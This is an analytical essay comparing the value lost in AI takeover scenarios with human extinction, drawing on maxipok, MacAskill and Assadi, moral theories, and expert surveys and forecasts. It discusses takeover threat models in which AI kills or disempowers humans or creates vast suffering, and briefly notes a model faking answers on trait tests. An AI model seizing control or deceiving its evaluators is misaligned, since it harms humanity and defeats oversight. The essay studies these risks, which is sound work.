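The case for this research is that these traits may be easier to influence than the ones that would keep AI safe. It might be very hard to build a system that reliably accepts human correction, but fairly easy to build one that isn't spiteful. Developers could train several models under different conditions, test them for the traits they want and deploy the best. Forethought calls this a "hail-mary effort" with a large chance of failure, partly because a model might recognize the test and fake its answers. It is also unclear whether traits that developers instil now would last after humans lost control. The proposal suggests experiments but gives no evidence that they would work, and Forethought considers even a success much worse than successful alignment.

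The small utopia is also worth less on this scale than Case 3 suggests. Forethought argues that an AI could spare people with little loss to itself because our solar system is a negligible fraction of the resources it could reach. But if value depends on the resources people have, a utopia confined to the solar system would also have a negligible fraction of the value of a good future, far below 0.05. The strongest reason to want it is that billions of people would live instead of dying, which the scale mostly leaves out. Even their survival could depend on the circumstances of the takeover. Redwood Research's notes on fatalities mention AIs competing in an industrial race, where sparing humans might put any one of them at too great a disadvantage.

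*Not all extinctions are equal* (Akova, 2026) compares ten extinction scenarios by how much people suffer, whether they consent, whether anyone planned the outcome, whether the decision was legitimate and whether the outcome is reversible. Akova argues that preventing the worse scenarios should take priority and get more resources. That is reasonable when other things are equal, but a worse scenario can deserve fewer resources if it is much less likely or harder to prevent. Akova's entries for misaligned AI and an asteroid are almost the same, with great suffering, no consent and no possibility of reversal. They leave out what the AI goes on to build, which accounts for most of the difference in long-run value, so they can't distinguish Case 2 from Case 4.

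### When the shared category is harmless

None of this matters much when the comparison is between existential risks and ordinary problems. On Bostrom's estimate of 10¹⁶ future lives on Earth, reducing the probability of an existential catastrophe by a millionth of a percentage point would be worth 100 million lives. If the catastrophe were a takeover that left 0.4 of the value, the figure would be 60 million. Someone deciding between that and saving a million lives today would make the same choice either way. (Thorstad objects that Bostrom's figure applies to the total risk over a billion years. Even a chance that small of surviving so long would require the risk per century to fall to roughly one in a million. But this affects both figures equally.)

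The shared category is also harmless when one programme is much more effective than the other. If an AI safety programme reduces takeover risk by ten times as much as a pandemic programme reduces extinction risk, it loses its higher ranking only if takeovers preserve more than nine-tenths of the value of a good future. If the pandemic programme reduces risk by more, it ranks higher under either method unless takeovers are worse than extinction.

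According to *Beyond Existential Risk*, Bostrom has said that the concept of existential risk is most useful when likely futures divide fairly sharply into very good and very bad ones, and less useful when they vary continuously. For the concept to be useful in comparing takeover with extinction, the very bad futures must also have values close to 0. If every future were either good or like Case 5, the division would still be sharp, but preventing a takeover would be worth one and a half times as much as preventing extinction.

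A rough estimate of *r* is often enough. Someone who is confident that *r* lies between 0 and 0.3 needs a more precise figure only when the AI safety programme cuts risk by between 1 and about 1.4 times as much as the pandemic programme, ignoring the corrections for later dangers. Outside that range, counting catastrophes ranks the two programmes in the same order as counting value. But no average value of *r* is enough to choose between preventing takeovers and making them less bad, because that choice depends on how likely each kind of takeover is and whether anyone can change those likelihoods.

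## Whether takeover leaves so little value that the difference can be ignored

Putting takeover and extinction in a single category is easiest to defend if almost every likely future is either close to the best possible or close to worthless. A takeover would then leave perhaps 0.1% of the value of a good future, and extinction would leave none. Treating the two losses as equal would introduce an error of about 0.1%, far smaller than the error in any estimate of how likely a takeover is.

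This defence works only if futures cluster at the two ends of the value scale and takeovers fall at the bottom. The published debate is mostly about the clustering and grew out of a disagreement over maxipok.

### Why Bostrom proposed maxipok

Bostrom defends maxipok by arguing that an existential catastrophe would destroy so much expected value that preventing one should be the dominant consideration whenever people act out of impersonal concern for humankind. He adds that altruism is too scarce to use on projects that feel good but achieve much less.

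Maxipok differs from maximin, which tells people to choose the action with the best worst-case outcome. Bostrom points out that nobody can rule out sudden destruction by a distant cosmic accident, so anyone following maximin would have to plan as if extinction were imminent. Maxipok avoids this problem because it depends on probabilities. Maximin would at least rank Case 5 below Case 1, however.

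Bostrom treats maxipok as only a rule of thumb because there are moral ends besides preventing existential catastrophe. His argument for it compares existential catastrophes only with ordinary good causes, so it gives no reason to think that two existential catastrophes are equally bad.

### Dichotomy

In *Beyond Existential Risk*, William MacAskill and Guive Assadi argue that maxipok would be justified if Dichotomy were true. They define Dichotomy as the claim that the difference human-originating intelligent life makes to the value of the universe is "very strongly bimodal, no matter what actions we take". This means that probable outcomes cluster at either low or near-zero value or at high value, with little probability in between, and that no action can move outcomes outside these two clusters.

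They also make maxipok more precise. In their version, when the stakes for the long-term future are highest, any action that is near-best overall is also close to near-best at reducing existential risk. "Near-best" might mean achieving 90% of the maximum possible impact, and "close to near-best" 88%.

To get from Dichotomy to this version of maxipok, they assume that people can change the total probability of the catastrophe cluster, and that differences within a cluster are very small compared with the gap between clusters. They don't challenge either assumption. But the second is close to the claim that takeover and extinction are equally bad. If the low cluster runs from 0 to 0.01, preventing a takeover is worth at least 99% as much as preventing extinction. If the cluster includes Case 5, it extends down to −0.5 and the second assumption is false.

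Even small differences in value between outcomes can matter when they are easy to produce. If the chance of a takeover is 10% and a future without one is worth 1, raising the value left after a takeover from 0 to 0.01 adds as much expected value as cutting the chance of takeover by 0.1 percentage points.

### Would civilizations converge on the best future?

MacAskill and Assadi consider three ways to justify Dichotomy, starting with Bostrom's remark that many sufficiently good civilizations would gradually approach the best path. They take this to mean that a civilization good enough to achieve, say, 1% of the possible value would go on to achieve 90%, much as an object passing a planet is either pulled in by its gravity or escapes.

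One argument for convergence is that as people get richer, they satisfy their desire for things for themselves fairly quickly, but may still want to do more good. In an extremely rich future, even a weak preference for doing good could therefore determine how people use most resources.

MacAskill and Assadi reply that some selfish desires are never satisfied. Someone might want to live as long as possible, or to collect star systems the way people collect stamps. People who do want to do good may be mistaken about what is good and fill space with temples to their god. MacAskill and Assadi also imagine a single immortal dictator with all the power, who might learn what is morally valuable and not care, or might deliberately avoid moral arguments that could change their mind. Forethought's *Against Maxipok*, a summary of the paper, says this dictator could be an uploaded human or an AI.

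If civilizations, including AI ones, did converge on the best future, that would count against putting takeover and extinction in the same category. A takeover would then rank near the top of the scale, while a pandemic that left no successor would remain at the bottom. Someone who accepts convergence could group the two only by arguing that it holds for human civilizations and not for AI ones, which the general argument for convergence doesn't show.

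### Is there a limit to how good a future can be?

Dichotomy might also be true if value has an upper limit that most surviving civilizations would come close to. MacAskill and Assadi give the example of bounded total utilitarianism, which adds up everyone's wellbeing and then converts the total into value using a curve that rises towards a ceiling:

V = f(v₁ + v₂ + … + vₙ)

Here each v is one individual's wellbeing, and f always increases but never passes the ceiling.

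They illustrate the appeal of this view with a "common-sense utopia" in which a hundred billion people are wonderfully happy and free, nature has recovered, and there is little suffering among animals or digital beings. Suppose we could exchange this world for a 99.9% chance of painless extinction and a 0.1% chance of something even better. Intuitively, no future is good enough to justify the gamble, which suggests that the utopia already has a significant fraction of the value of the best possible future.

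The ceiling has to be at a fairly specific height, low enough for most futures to come close to it but high enough that the present world hasn't already. If aliens already have an enormous amount of wellbeing, anything we do changes the total only slightly, and over such a small range value rises almost linearly with wellbeing. Someone who accepts the ceiling should then act much like someone who doesn't, although they should care much more about losses than gains. It also seems absurd for the right action today to depend on how happy aliens or ancient civilizations are.

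The most serious problem is that badness doesn't seem to have a similar limit. The authors imagine an "infernotopia" that uses all the resources of the solar system to keep a huge number of beings in excruciating pain. Making it ten times larger seems to make it far worse, perhaps ten times as bad. On that assumption, someone facing the original infernotopia should risk the larger one only if the gamble also offers more than a 90% chance of a painless end. (The paper says less than 10%, which reverses the arithmetic.)

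Survival could have negative expected value if there is a low limit on how good the future can be but no limit on how bad it can be. If common-sense utopia is close to the upper limit, and roughly 10²² star systems are within reach, then even a chance slightly above one in 10²² that someone will use all of those systems to create suffering would be enough. Someone who accepted this might have reason to promote extinction, which is the opposite of what maxipok recommends.

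A low ceiling would also raise the value of Case 3, in which an AI takes most of the universe, does nothing bad with it and leaves humans a solar system where they could live as in common-sense utopia. That future might then be close to the best possible, with a value close to 1 rather than 0.05, which would put takeover and extinction at opposite ends of the scale.

### Does only the best use of resources matter?

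The strongest argument for the shared category is what MacAskill and Assadi call "extremity of the best". They call whatever produces the most value from a given amount of resources "valorium". If pleasure were the only good, for example, valorium might be the computer hardware that generates the most pleasure per unit of energy. According to the argument, a future devoted to valorium would be enormously good, and nearly all others would be worth almost nothing by comparison.

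They define extremity of the best in terms of how people or other agents are likely to use resources if there is no early extinction. It holds if these uses, excluding harmful ones and those close to the best, produce on average less than a thousandth as much value per unit of resources as the best uses.

Some people describe experiences that seem far better than anything else in their lives. Bertrand Russell wrote that he would often have given up the rest of his life for a few hours of the ecstasy of love. In one survey, over half the respondents said their most intense experience was at least twice as intense as their second most intense. But the perceived strength of light and sound grows much more slowly than their physical strength, and there is some evidence that pleasure works similarly. Both could be true if pleasure levels off within each kind of experience while some kinds are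 vastly better than others.

MacAskill and Assadi also consider a choice between ten years as good as the best moments of one's life and a 0.1% chance of ten years of the best possible experience, with ten neutral years otherwise. If the best possible experience were more than a thousand times better, the gamble would have the higher expected value. They think the guaranteed ten years is intuitively better, or at least not clearly worse. But humans didn't evolve to be happy, and other beings might be capable of much greater joy. They conclude that we should be agnostic.

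They argue that although almost all *possible* ways of using matter are worthless, it doesn't follow that almost all *likely* ways are. Most arrangements of matter aren't a working car, yet General Motors produces cars. Similarly, showing that most possible goals for an AI are worthless wouldn't show that the goals an AI is likely to have are worthless.

If extremity of the best is true, most takeovers would be close to extinction in value, but so would many futures in which humans keep control. People who spent their resources on ordinary happy lives might create less than a thousandth of the possible value. Preventing a takeover would then be valuable mainly because humans might be more likely than the AI to find valorium and want to produce it. The view also doesn't bring the value of Case 5 close to zero, since the definition leaves out harmful uses of resources.

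### Futures in the middle

MacAskill and Assadi make two more general arguments against Dichotomy. The first is that different groups might divide up space, and some might use their territory much better than others. If groups producing valorium held 30% of the resources and everyone else produced nothing of value, the future would have about 30% of the best possible value. The second is that individuals might divide their own resources between doing good and other aims.

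The paper's other argument is about uncertainty. If we don't know whether the true distribution of future value has two peaks or is spread out, averaging the possibilities puts some probability in the middle. The paper admits this is too quick, because the stakes might be much higher if Dichotomy is true, and high stakes could outweigh the other possibilities in an expected value calculation. But the same reasoning would favour increasingly extreme theories. If a theory on which the best use of resources is a thousand times better than the rest can dominate the calculation, so can one on which it is a hundred thousand or ten billion times better, and nobody can confidently give each of these theories a low enough probability to prevent this.

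Middling futures matter for today's decisions only if what people do now can have lasting effects. MacAskill and Assadi therefore rely on lock-in, where civilization enters a state that it is extremely unlikely ever to leave. They think lock-in this century is at least as likely as extinction. An AI assigned to enforce a constitution could make exact copies of itself, keep backups in many places and check later versions against the original. Events before lock-in could also have permanent effects. A dictator with a secure hold on power for only ten years might use that time to secure another twenty, and by then might have AI capable of making the regime permanent.

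*Why are longtermists so much less focused on human extinction these days?*, a forum post about people who prioritize the very long-run future, is more sceptical. It argues that predictably affecting the world trillions of years from now is extremely hard, and that extinction is a clear example of something that would do so. Takeover is harder to classify because the AI's goals might change. If the AI keeps its original goals indefinitely, takeover locks in the far future as much as extinction does. If its goals drift, nobody can infer the value of the far future from the original ones.

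### What follows for takeover

*Beyond Existential Risk* doesn't show that takeovers leave a middling amount of value. In its example of humans preserved like giant pandas, the future has almost no value by stipulation. Most of its argument concerns how much futures without an existential catastrophe can vary in value.

The truth of Dichotomy doesn't determine whether takeover is about as bad as extinction. If human-controlled futures are spread evenly between 0 and 1 but every takeover leaves 0.001, Dichotomy is false, yet takeover and extinction are almost equally bad. If instead every future is worth exactly 0 or 1, Dichotomy is true, but takeover could still be much better than extinction on average. For example, if 30% of takeovers lead to 1, the average residual value is 0.3, although no single takeover leaves anything close to 0.3. Anyone deciding which risk to reduce needs to know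 how often takeovers lead to futures near 1 rather than near 0.

The arguments about dividing resources and about lock-in do apply to takeover. Several AI systems with different goals might share control, or humans might keep a territory, and the total value would depend on how much each got. Lock-in could make that division permanent. An outcome of intermediate value could therefore happen and last, but these arguments don't show that it is likely.

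### Is maxipok still a useful heuristic?

Cotton-Barratt, who proposed the expected-value definition with Ord, objected in comments on the Effective Altruism Forum that maxipok is a heuristic and so can't be true or false. He said people should judge it by how often it gives good answers, especially compared with other rules they could realistically follow. He distinguishes it from "strong maxipok", the claim that nearly everyone with impartial aims should adopt the rule as a guiding principle. He thinks the paper mostly argues against the strong claim, which he also rejects.

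He also thinks MacAskill and Assadi chose an implausibly strong version of Dichotomy, one he doubts Bostrom would have accepted. He finds a weaker version much more intuitive. On that version, most things that could be locked in and would move us away from the best outcomes would leave the future less than 10% as good as it would otherwise have been, so they would count as existential catastrophes themselves. There could be exceptions, such as splitting the universe equally between a civilization that does good things with its half and one that doesn't, but the rule might still guide many decisions.

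Cotton-Barratt acknowledges that the paper openly replaces Bostrom's maxipok rule with a more precise claim. But he objects that showing some better actions exist isn't enough to discard a heuristic. He would want practical guidelines for finding those actions, and an argument that looking for them does more good than following maxipok.

That is a reasonable defence of maxipok for deciding whether to work on existential risk at all. If takeovers are among the lock-ins he describes and none has negative value, preventing one is worth between 90% and 100% as much as preventing extinction, so maxipok would also compare takeover with extinction fairly well. But "less than 10% as good" has no lower limit, so it could include Case 5.

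### The comparison under different moral theories

The values assigned to the five cases roughly follow from adding up everyone's welfare. The same events have different values under other moral theories, so the comparison needs more detail about the cases. Suppose that most living people survive in Case 3, that the AI civilization in Case 4 consists of vast numbers of happy minds with no human descendants, and that the AI in Case 5 tortures living people and new minds. The table compares each outcome with the pandemic in Case 1.

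| Moral theory | Case 2: worthless AI civilization | Case 3: humans keep a small share | Case 4: happy AI civilization, no humans | Case 5: vast suffering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Totalism | Equal | Better | Better | Worse |
| Only the best use of resources counts for much | Equal | Almost equal | Almost equal, unless the AI pursues the best use | Worse |
| Person-affecting | Equal | Better | Equal | Worse |
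| Human-centred | Equal | Better | Equal or slightly better | Worse |
| Only suffering counts | Equal | Worse | Equal if nobody suffers, otherwise worse | Much worse |

Totalism is the view that the best outcome is the one with the greatest total welfare. In the simple version Bostrom uses, two similar lives are worth twice as much as one, and it makes no difference when people live or whether they already exist. On this view, if the happy minds in Case 4 count as fully as people do, Case 4 is far better than Case 3 because there are so many more of them.

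MacAskill and Assadi describe, without endorsing, a view on which only the best use of resources counts for much. On this view, Cases 3 and 4 are both close to extinction in value. Case 4 could still be worth 0.4 if the AI devoted two-fifths of its resources to valorium, but a civilization full of ordinary happiness would be worth almost nothing. Case 5 is worse, but how much worse depends on whether suffering can be as extreme as the best experiences, which the view leaves open.

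On person-affecting views, Case 3 is much better than Case 1 because most living people survive. The happy minds in Case 4 don't make up for the deaths, because those minds would have missed nothing if they had never existed. Bostrom points out that even someone who counts only the interests of particular people should care about how resources are used in the long run. With advanced technology, people might live for as long as they had the resources to sustain themselves. The survivors in Case 3 could therefore still lose an enormous amount of life.

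The number of deaths also matters, although Redwood Research expects it to make little difference to decisions on typical worldviews. Suppose a funder cares only about deaths among the eight billion people alive today. As in the earlier example, the funder can support an AI safety programme that cuts the risk of a takeover by 0.2 percentage points or a pandemic programme that cuts the risk of extinction by 0.1. The pandemic programme saves 8 million lives in expectation. The AI safety programme saves 4 million if a takeover would kill 25% of people and 14.4 million if it would kill 90%, so the choice between the programmes depends on the disagreement over how many people a takeover would kill.

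Bostrom quotes the philosopher Robert Adams for a human-centred view. Adams bases concern about the future on loyalty to a shared human project, which includes the search for knowledge, cultural traditions, a better society, and people's hopes for their children and grandchildren. He stresses continuity, so happy minds with no connection to human history wouldn't replace what the pandemic destroys. An AI civilization that continued human science and music might preserve some of the project, so Case 4 could be slightly better than Case 1. In Case 3, the project continues with far less room to develop. Adams's view alone doesn't explain why the suffering of non-human minds matters, but the torture of living people is enough to make Case 5 worse than Case 1.

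The table shows the strictest kind of view that gives priority to preventing suffering, on which happiness counts for nothing. Case 3 is then worse than an empty world because the surviving humans will suffer at least occasionally. On milder views, good lives can outweigh some suffering, so Case 3 and Case 4 could both be better than Case 1. MacAskill and Assadi discuss one such view, which limits how good an outcome can be but not how bad. Someone who accepts it might think Case 3 very good but would still give great weight to even a tiny chance of Case 5.

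Under all of these theories, Case 2 is as bad as Case 1. They disagree most about Cases 3 and 4, which totalism ranks in the opposite order from the person-affecting and human-centred views. This disagreement would matter to developers who wanted to make a takeover less bad in case they failed to prevent one. On a person-affecting view, they should try hardest to make the AI spare people, while a totalist would care more about whether the AI's own civilization was valuable.

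### Published views on residual value

Published views on the value of the future after an AI takeover range from negative to a substantial part of the value of a good future. They are mostly arguments or examples rather than estimates on a shared scale.

Arguments that a takeover would leave almost no value often start from a future in which nobody exists to benefit, such as Bostrom's future of unconscious machines. Another argument relies on extremity of the best, which implies that even a civilization of happy beings would be almost worthless if it missed the best use of its resources.

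*Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* describes something close to Case 3, in which humanity survives and flourishes as far as a limited share of resources allows. Like Forethought's proposal for a small utopia, it relies on the idea that a powerful AI could spare people using few of its resources. The AI would still have to care enough to give up those resources, and the post suggests that training on human data might produce that much concern. It compares this concern to how humans would probably feel about letting a civilization of intelligent octopuses die out.

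Some participants in the debate over whether to delay AI expect a takeover to leave substantial value. They argue that AI systems could build a flourishing civilization across space without humans, so the loss of an astronomically large future is a stronger reason to prevent an asteroid impact than to prevent a takeover. This is a reason the value could be high, but spreading through space doesn't guarantee that, since the civilization in Case 2 could do it too.

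MacAskill agrees, in a forum comment, that there would still be a long-term future after a takeover. He thinks humans survive in most worlds where AI disempowers humanity, and that AI settles space in essentially all of them. He therefore says AI safety is about who guides the future rather than whether there will be one. He puts the chance that some event by 2100 permanently prevents Earth-originating life from spreading to the stars below 1%, partly because he expects another technological species to evolve if a pandemic kills everyone. He puts the chance of an event that meaningfully affects the long-term value of civilization above 50%, though somewhat lower if the effect has to be predictable. These are his personal estimates, and they don't cover how much value a takeover would leave.

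Others think the value could be negative, because whoever controls the future could create suffering. MacAskill and Assadi observe that society under an all-powerful dictator could be anything from maximally good to maximally bad, depending on what the dictator wanted. They expect some future actors to try to maximize the good and far fewer to try to maximize the bad. If AI systems follow the same pattern, takeovers like Case 5 would be rare, but each would offset ten like Case 3 on the scale of the five cases.

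## How surveys, forecasts and debates count the two, and proposals to separate them

Nearly all the numbers people quote about AI risk leave out how much value would remain after a takeover. Surveys usually ask for a single probability that covers both human extinction and loss of control. Readers can't tell from the answer how likely a respondent thinks each outcome is, or how much value they expect a takeover to leave.

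### One question about two outcomes

The best-known numbers come from AI Impacts, a research project that since 2016 has surveyed people who publish at leading AI conferences and journals. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), a study of an audience at Harvard, quotes the main question from the 2023 round, in which respondents estimated the probability that future AI advances will cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Their median answer was 5% and the mean was 16.2%.

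The latest round, AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, came out in September 2026 but reports answers from December 2024. The median had doubled to 10% and the mean had risen to 18.3%, according to *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian business site Portfolio. The doubling overstates the change, because 51% of respondents across all versions of the question gave at least 10%, and the median would have fallen below 10% if one respondent in fifty had answered 5% instead. AI Impacts invited almost 20,000 researchers, and about a tenth replied. The survey team thinks the sample has too few people from the leading AI companies, which now publish less at the venues the survey draws on.

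AI Impacts randomly assigns respondents to one of three versions of the question. One adds a time limit of a hundred years, and another asks about extinction or disempowerment caused by people's inability to control future AI systems. AI Impacts' *FAQ* gives the 2023 medians as 5% or 10%, with the version about control getting 10%. This is odd because losing control of AI is only one of the ways AI advances could cause such an outcome, so it can't be more likely than all of them combined. Different people answered each version, so no individual was inconsistent. But if a change of wording can double the median, removing disempowerment from the question might also change it substantially.

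The word "similarly" in the question means that disempowerment must be as permanent and severe as extinction, or nearly so, but respondents must decide for themselves what qualifies. Cases 2 and 4 clearly count because everyone dies, even though Case 4 leaves 0.4 of the value of a good future. Case 5 presumably counts too. In Case 3, humans have permanently lost control but still live in a protected area, and respondents could disagree about whether that is similarly severe. The question also covers some outcomes without a takeover. If terrorists used AI to design the virus in Case 1, "AI advances" would have caused human extinction although no AI had seized power.

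Respondents also divide up the probability of different long-run effects of very advanced AI, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad". *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports that the median probability of an extremely bad outcome, with human extinction as the example, was 5% in the 2016 round. This question is about value, whereas the one about extinction and disempowerment is mostly about what will happen, so the answers could in principle differ. A commenter on *AI Impacts survey December 2023 edition*, a forum post about the results, suggested that some respondents might think severe disempowerment is good. The commenter had misread which two questions people were comparing, but someone who expects a wise AI to run the world well could indeed give a high probability of disempowerment and a low probability of anything bad.

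In summarizing the 2023 results, the survey's organizers nevertheless described the outcomes as being "as bad as human extinction". This equates the losses, which goes further than putting the two in one class. The question's wording gives some support for this if "severe" refers to lost value, but less if it refers to lost power.

Suppose three respondents all answer 10%. One expects outcomes like Case 4, another like Case 2 and the third like Case 5. If the future would otherwise be worth 1, their expected losses are 0.06, 0.10 and 0.15. The third respondent's expected loss from AI is two and a half times the first's, but the survey records the same answer for both.

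### How the wording disappears

People who repeat the result often mention extinction but leave out disempowerment, as Gizmodo does in its headline, *Researchers Say There's a 5% Chance That AI Will Cause Human Extinction*. Portfolio warns its readers that the question is broader than extinction. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* gives the full wording but criticizes the survey for framing the question this way. AI Impacts defends the result partly by pointing out that researchers who had hardly thought about smarter-than-human machines gave the same 5% median. That is decent evidence that the figure didn't come from worried people being more likely to respond, but it doesn't help separate extinction from disempowerment.

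Other surveys have copied the category. The Harvard study used an adapted version, and its audience's median answer before the event was between 40% and 60%. In February 2026, 59 people attending a summit on existential risk gave a median of 25% for human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100. That wording leaves out "severe", so it would also include permanent rule by a benevolent AI. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) put the question to 241 models from 33 developers and found a median of 10%. The paper warns that the answers probably reflect training data, including published polls of experts, so they aren't independent evidence about the risk.

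People often give their "p(doom)", their personal estimate of the probability that AI causes a catastrophe. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) explains that some mean literal extinction, while others include the collapse of civilization or loss of control over society. Two people with the same p(doom) may therefore mean different events, and two estimates may differ partly because people define doom differently.

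Some news coverage conflated extinction with loss of control in September 2026, after a researcher resigned from Anthropic with a warning that AI could kill everyone. Evan Hubinger, who works on alignment at the company, put the chance of human extinction from AI within the next decade above 10%, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). At about the same time, Paul Christiano warned of a "meaningful risk" of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term". Chivers (2026) reported his warning under the headline *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*, although Christiano's words describe loss of control rather than extinction.

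Hubinger's 10% is close to the median in the AI Impacts survey but is much more pessimistic. It covers only extinction within ten years, while the survey's main question also covers disempowerment and has no time limit. If AI would cause extinction only through a takeover, and one takeover in three would lead to extinction, a 10% chance of extinction would imply a 30% chance of takeover.

### Forecasts that count deaths

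The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), which studies how well people predict events, asks about extinction separately. Participants in its 2022 tournament estimated the probability that AI would cause human extinction (a population below 5,000) by 2100, and the probability that AI would cause a catastrophe in which at least 10% of people died within five years. The median expert estimates were 3% for extinction and 12% for the catastrophe. For superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions, the medians were about 0.4% and 2%.

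Anyone can in principle check these outcomes by counting people, without judging how severe a loss of power is. But a takeover that kills no one is counted in neither number, even if it destroys as much value as Case 3. The institute still uses a threshold for deaths. In late spring 2026, it asked forecasters about an AI catastrophe that would kill at least 10% of the world's population, according to Insider.gr's *Bloomberg*, a Greek version of a Bloomberg article.

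Case 1 in the table is a pandemic of any origin. The entries for the 2025 debate use the debate's own definition of extinction, which is the end of Earth-originating intelligent life.

| Case | AI Impacts question | FRI: extinction from AI | FRI: AI kills at least 10% | Extinction in the 2025 debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Pandemic, no successor | Only if AI advances caused it | Only if AI caused it | Only if AI caused it | Yes |
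| 2. AI kills everyone, civilization without value | Yes | Yes | Yes, if quick enough | Disputed |
| 3. AI in control, humans keep a small share | Depends on "severe" | No | Only if enough people die | No |
| 4. AI kills everyone, much of value remains | Yes | Yes | Yes, if quick enough | No |
| 5. AI creates vast suffering | Yes | Only if almost no humans survive | Only if enough people die | No |

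Subtracting FRI's 3% from the 10% in the AI Impacts survey doesn't show that experts see a 7% chance of disempowerment without extinction, because the two groups consist of different people, who answered in different years and with different time limits. Subtracting medians is also unreliable because the respondent in the middle on one question may not be in the middle on another. Someone in the discussion of *Existential risk from AI survey results* faced a similar problem with an older poll that had asked only about extinction from superintelligent AI. They considered whether extinction might make up less than a quarter of the total existential risk from AI, which would explain a gap between the polls, but thought this unlikely.

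IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* describes a study by MIT researchers that sets a much lower bar for a catastrophe, at more than a million deaths or over $100 billion in losses. The study's panel of 272 experts judged 18 of 24 kinds of risk to have more than a 10% chance of causing catastrophic harm by 2030. The same article mentions the tournament's 3%. The panel's higher estimates don't conflict with that figure, because a million deaths is one eight-thousandth of the world's population.

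The most informative forecasts give separate probabilities for takeover and deaths. In a 2023 post about his views on "doom", Christiano put the probability of an AI takeover at 22%. He gave a 20% chance that most humans would die within ten years of AI becoming powerful enough to make human labour obsolete, with 11 percentage points coming from takeover and 9 from other causes. He also gave a 46% chance that humanity would somehow irreversibly mess up its future in the same ten years.

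These three numbers describe overlapping events, and which one is relevant depends on the question. A person worried about their own children would look at the 20%, someone who cares mainly about who controls the future would look at the 22%, and someone who counts every ruined future would look at the 46%. Christiano's numbers also show that he did not expect every takeover to kill most people. They don't measure how much value would remain after a takeover, and "most humans die" is a weaker condition than extinction.

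### From takeover to existential catastrophe

A 2021 report by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, treats the step from takeover to existential catastrophe as a separate premise. Carlsmith breaks the risk by 2070 into six premises and estimates the probability of each, assuming the earlier ones hold. The first five start with the development of capable AI systems that plan and act, and end with the permanent disempowerment of almost all humans. Their combined probability is about 5.4% (0.65 × 0.8 × 0.4 × 0.65 × 0.4). He gives 95% to the sixth premise, that this disempowerment would be an existential catastrophe, which lowers the total to 5.1%. He later raised his overall estimate to more than 10%.

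Most estimates don't show this step separately, so it is useful that Carlsmith's does. He gives it a probability below 100%, which allows that a future in the hands of AI systems might turn out well. He takes the concept of existential catastrophe from Ord, so the estimate depends on how much of humanity's potential would remain. Reviewers of the report gave overall probabilities from far below 1% to more than 77%, but that range reflects disagreements about all six premises.

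The 95% is a probability that the loss passes some threshold, not an estimate of how large the loss is. Suppose the other 5% of takeovers leave a future worth 1. If the 95% all look like Case 2, the average residual value is 0.05, and a 5.4% chance of takeover lowers expected value by 0.051. If they all look like Case 5, the average is −0.425 and the expected loss rises to 0.077. With a threshold of 0.5, they could all look like Case 4, which would leave 0.43 on average and make the expected loss 0.031. Carlsmith's headline number would be the same each time, although the expected loss varies by a factor of 2.5.

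Ord's estimates in *The Precipice* don't separate the probability of an AI takeover from the probability that a takeover would be an existential catastrophe. In 2020 he put the chance of an existential catastrophe in the next century at one in ten from unaligned AI, one in thirty from engineered pandemics, and one in six from all causes. He meant these as rough guides to the size of each risk. Many readers have treated the one in ten as the probability of a takeover, but Ord's definition excludes takeovers that leave a lot of value. Multiplying his figure by the average loss from all takeovers would therefore discount for those takeovers twice.

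If Ord thought that four-fifths of AI takeovers would destroy humanity's potential, his one-in-ten estimate of existential risk from AI would correspond to a 12.5% probability of takeover. The four-fifths is hypothetical, and his published figures don't include a real value. In those figures, the risk from AI is three times the risk from engineered pandemics.

### The debate of March 2025

The problem arose in a debate held from 17 to 23 March 2025 on the Effective Altruism Forum, a website for people trying to do the most good with their time and money. Users rated their agreement, on a scale from strong disagreement to strong agreement, with the claim that extra effort does more good by "reducing the chance of our extinction" than by "increasing the value of futures where we survive". They could add a comment, and the week included a live discussion with MacAskill.

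The organizers defined "our" to mean all Earth-originating intelligent life, because they thought most of the future's value probably lay in worlds where digital minds flourish. They counted irreversibly bad futures, such as one with an immortal dictator or vast suffering, on the other side of the question. They treated the two sides as mutually exclusive; otherwise, someone who thought that preventing extinction was the best way to raise the value of the future would have had no clear way to vote.

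As a result, preventing most AI takeovers no longer counted as preventing extinction. The announcement called this "a feature not a bug" for a world like Case 4, where conscious AI systems live good lives after killing all humans. It suggested that people who thought such a future both bad and likely might have a reason to disagree with the statement.

MacAskill expected the word "extinction" to confuse people, and he proposed distinguishing human extinction from total extinction. He thought the organizers' definition was conceptually the cleanest, but pointed out that it classified most work on AI safety and alignment as improving futures where "we" survive, which is very different from how people had traditionally presented the risk of takeover. Two voters who rejected the statement would appear on the scale to agree, even if one thought the most important task in the world was to stop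 a superintelligence from killing every human being and the other thought humans were safe and wanted to improve their institutions.

People also disagreed about Case 2. The definition seems to exclude it, because the AI is intelligent and comes from Earth. But one of the organizers replied that a world with no humans and many unconscious AI systems was meant to count as extinction, and was one of the key scenarios. They suggested adding sentience or moral value to the definition. Someone else asked whether an AI is "life" at all. Greaves's definition of extinction deals with this by requiring sentience, but then voters have to predict whether the AI would be conscious. MacAskill thought it at least 80% likely that there would be many conscious AIs after a takeover, while the person he was debating expected none.

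Participants' estimates of the chance of extinction this century depended heavily on these choices. One participant put it well below 1%, mainly because they struggled to imagine a disaster caused by AI that left no AI behind. A second participant replied with a proposal to include disasters that make later extinction unavoidable, such as the loss of humans and most other mammals with no technological species ever evolving again, and put the chance of reaching such a point at 1% to 5%. A third said about 90%, because they expected a misaligned superintelligence to wipe out the biosphere and didn't think AI successors would count as life or matter morally. Part of this range comes from different predictions about AI, but a large part of the third estimate would no longer count as extinction if a surviving AI were classified as life that matters morally.

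Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research objected that he could not tell how to vote. He guessed that perhaps a third of misaligned takeovers would end in human extinction, by which he meant basically all humans dying within a hundred years. He thought preventing takeover was a good use of extra effort, so his vote depended on how the organizers classified the other two-thirds.

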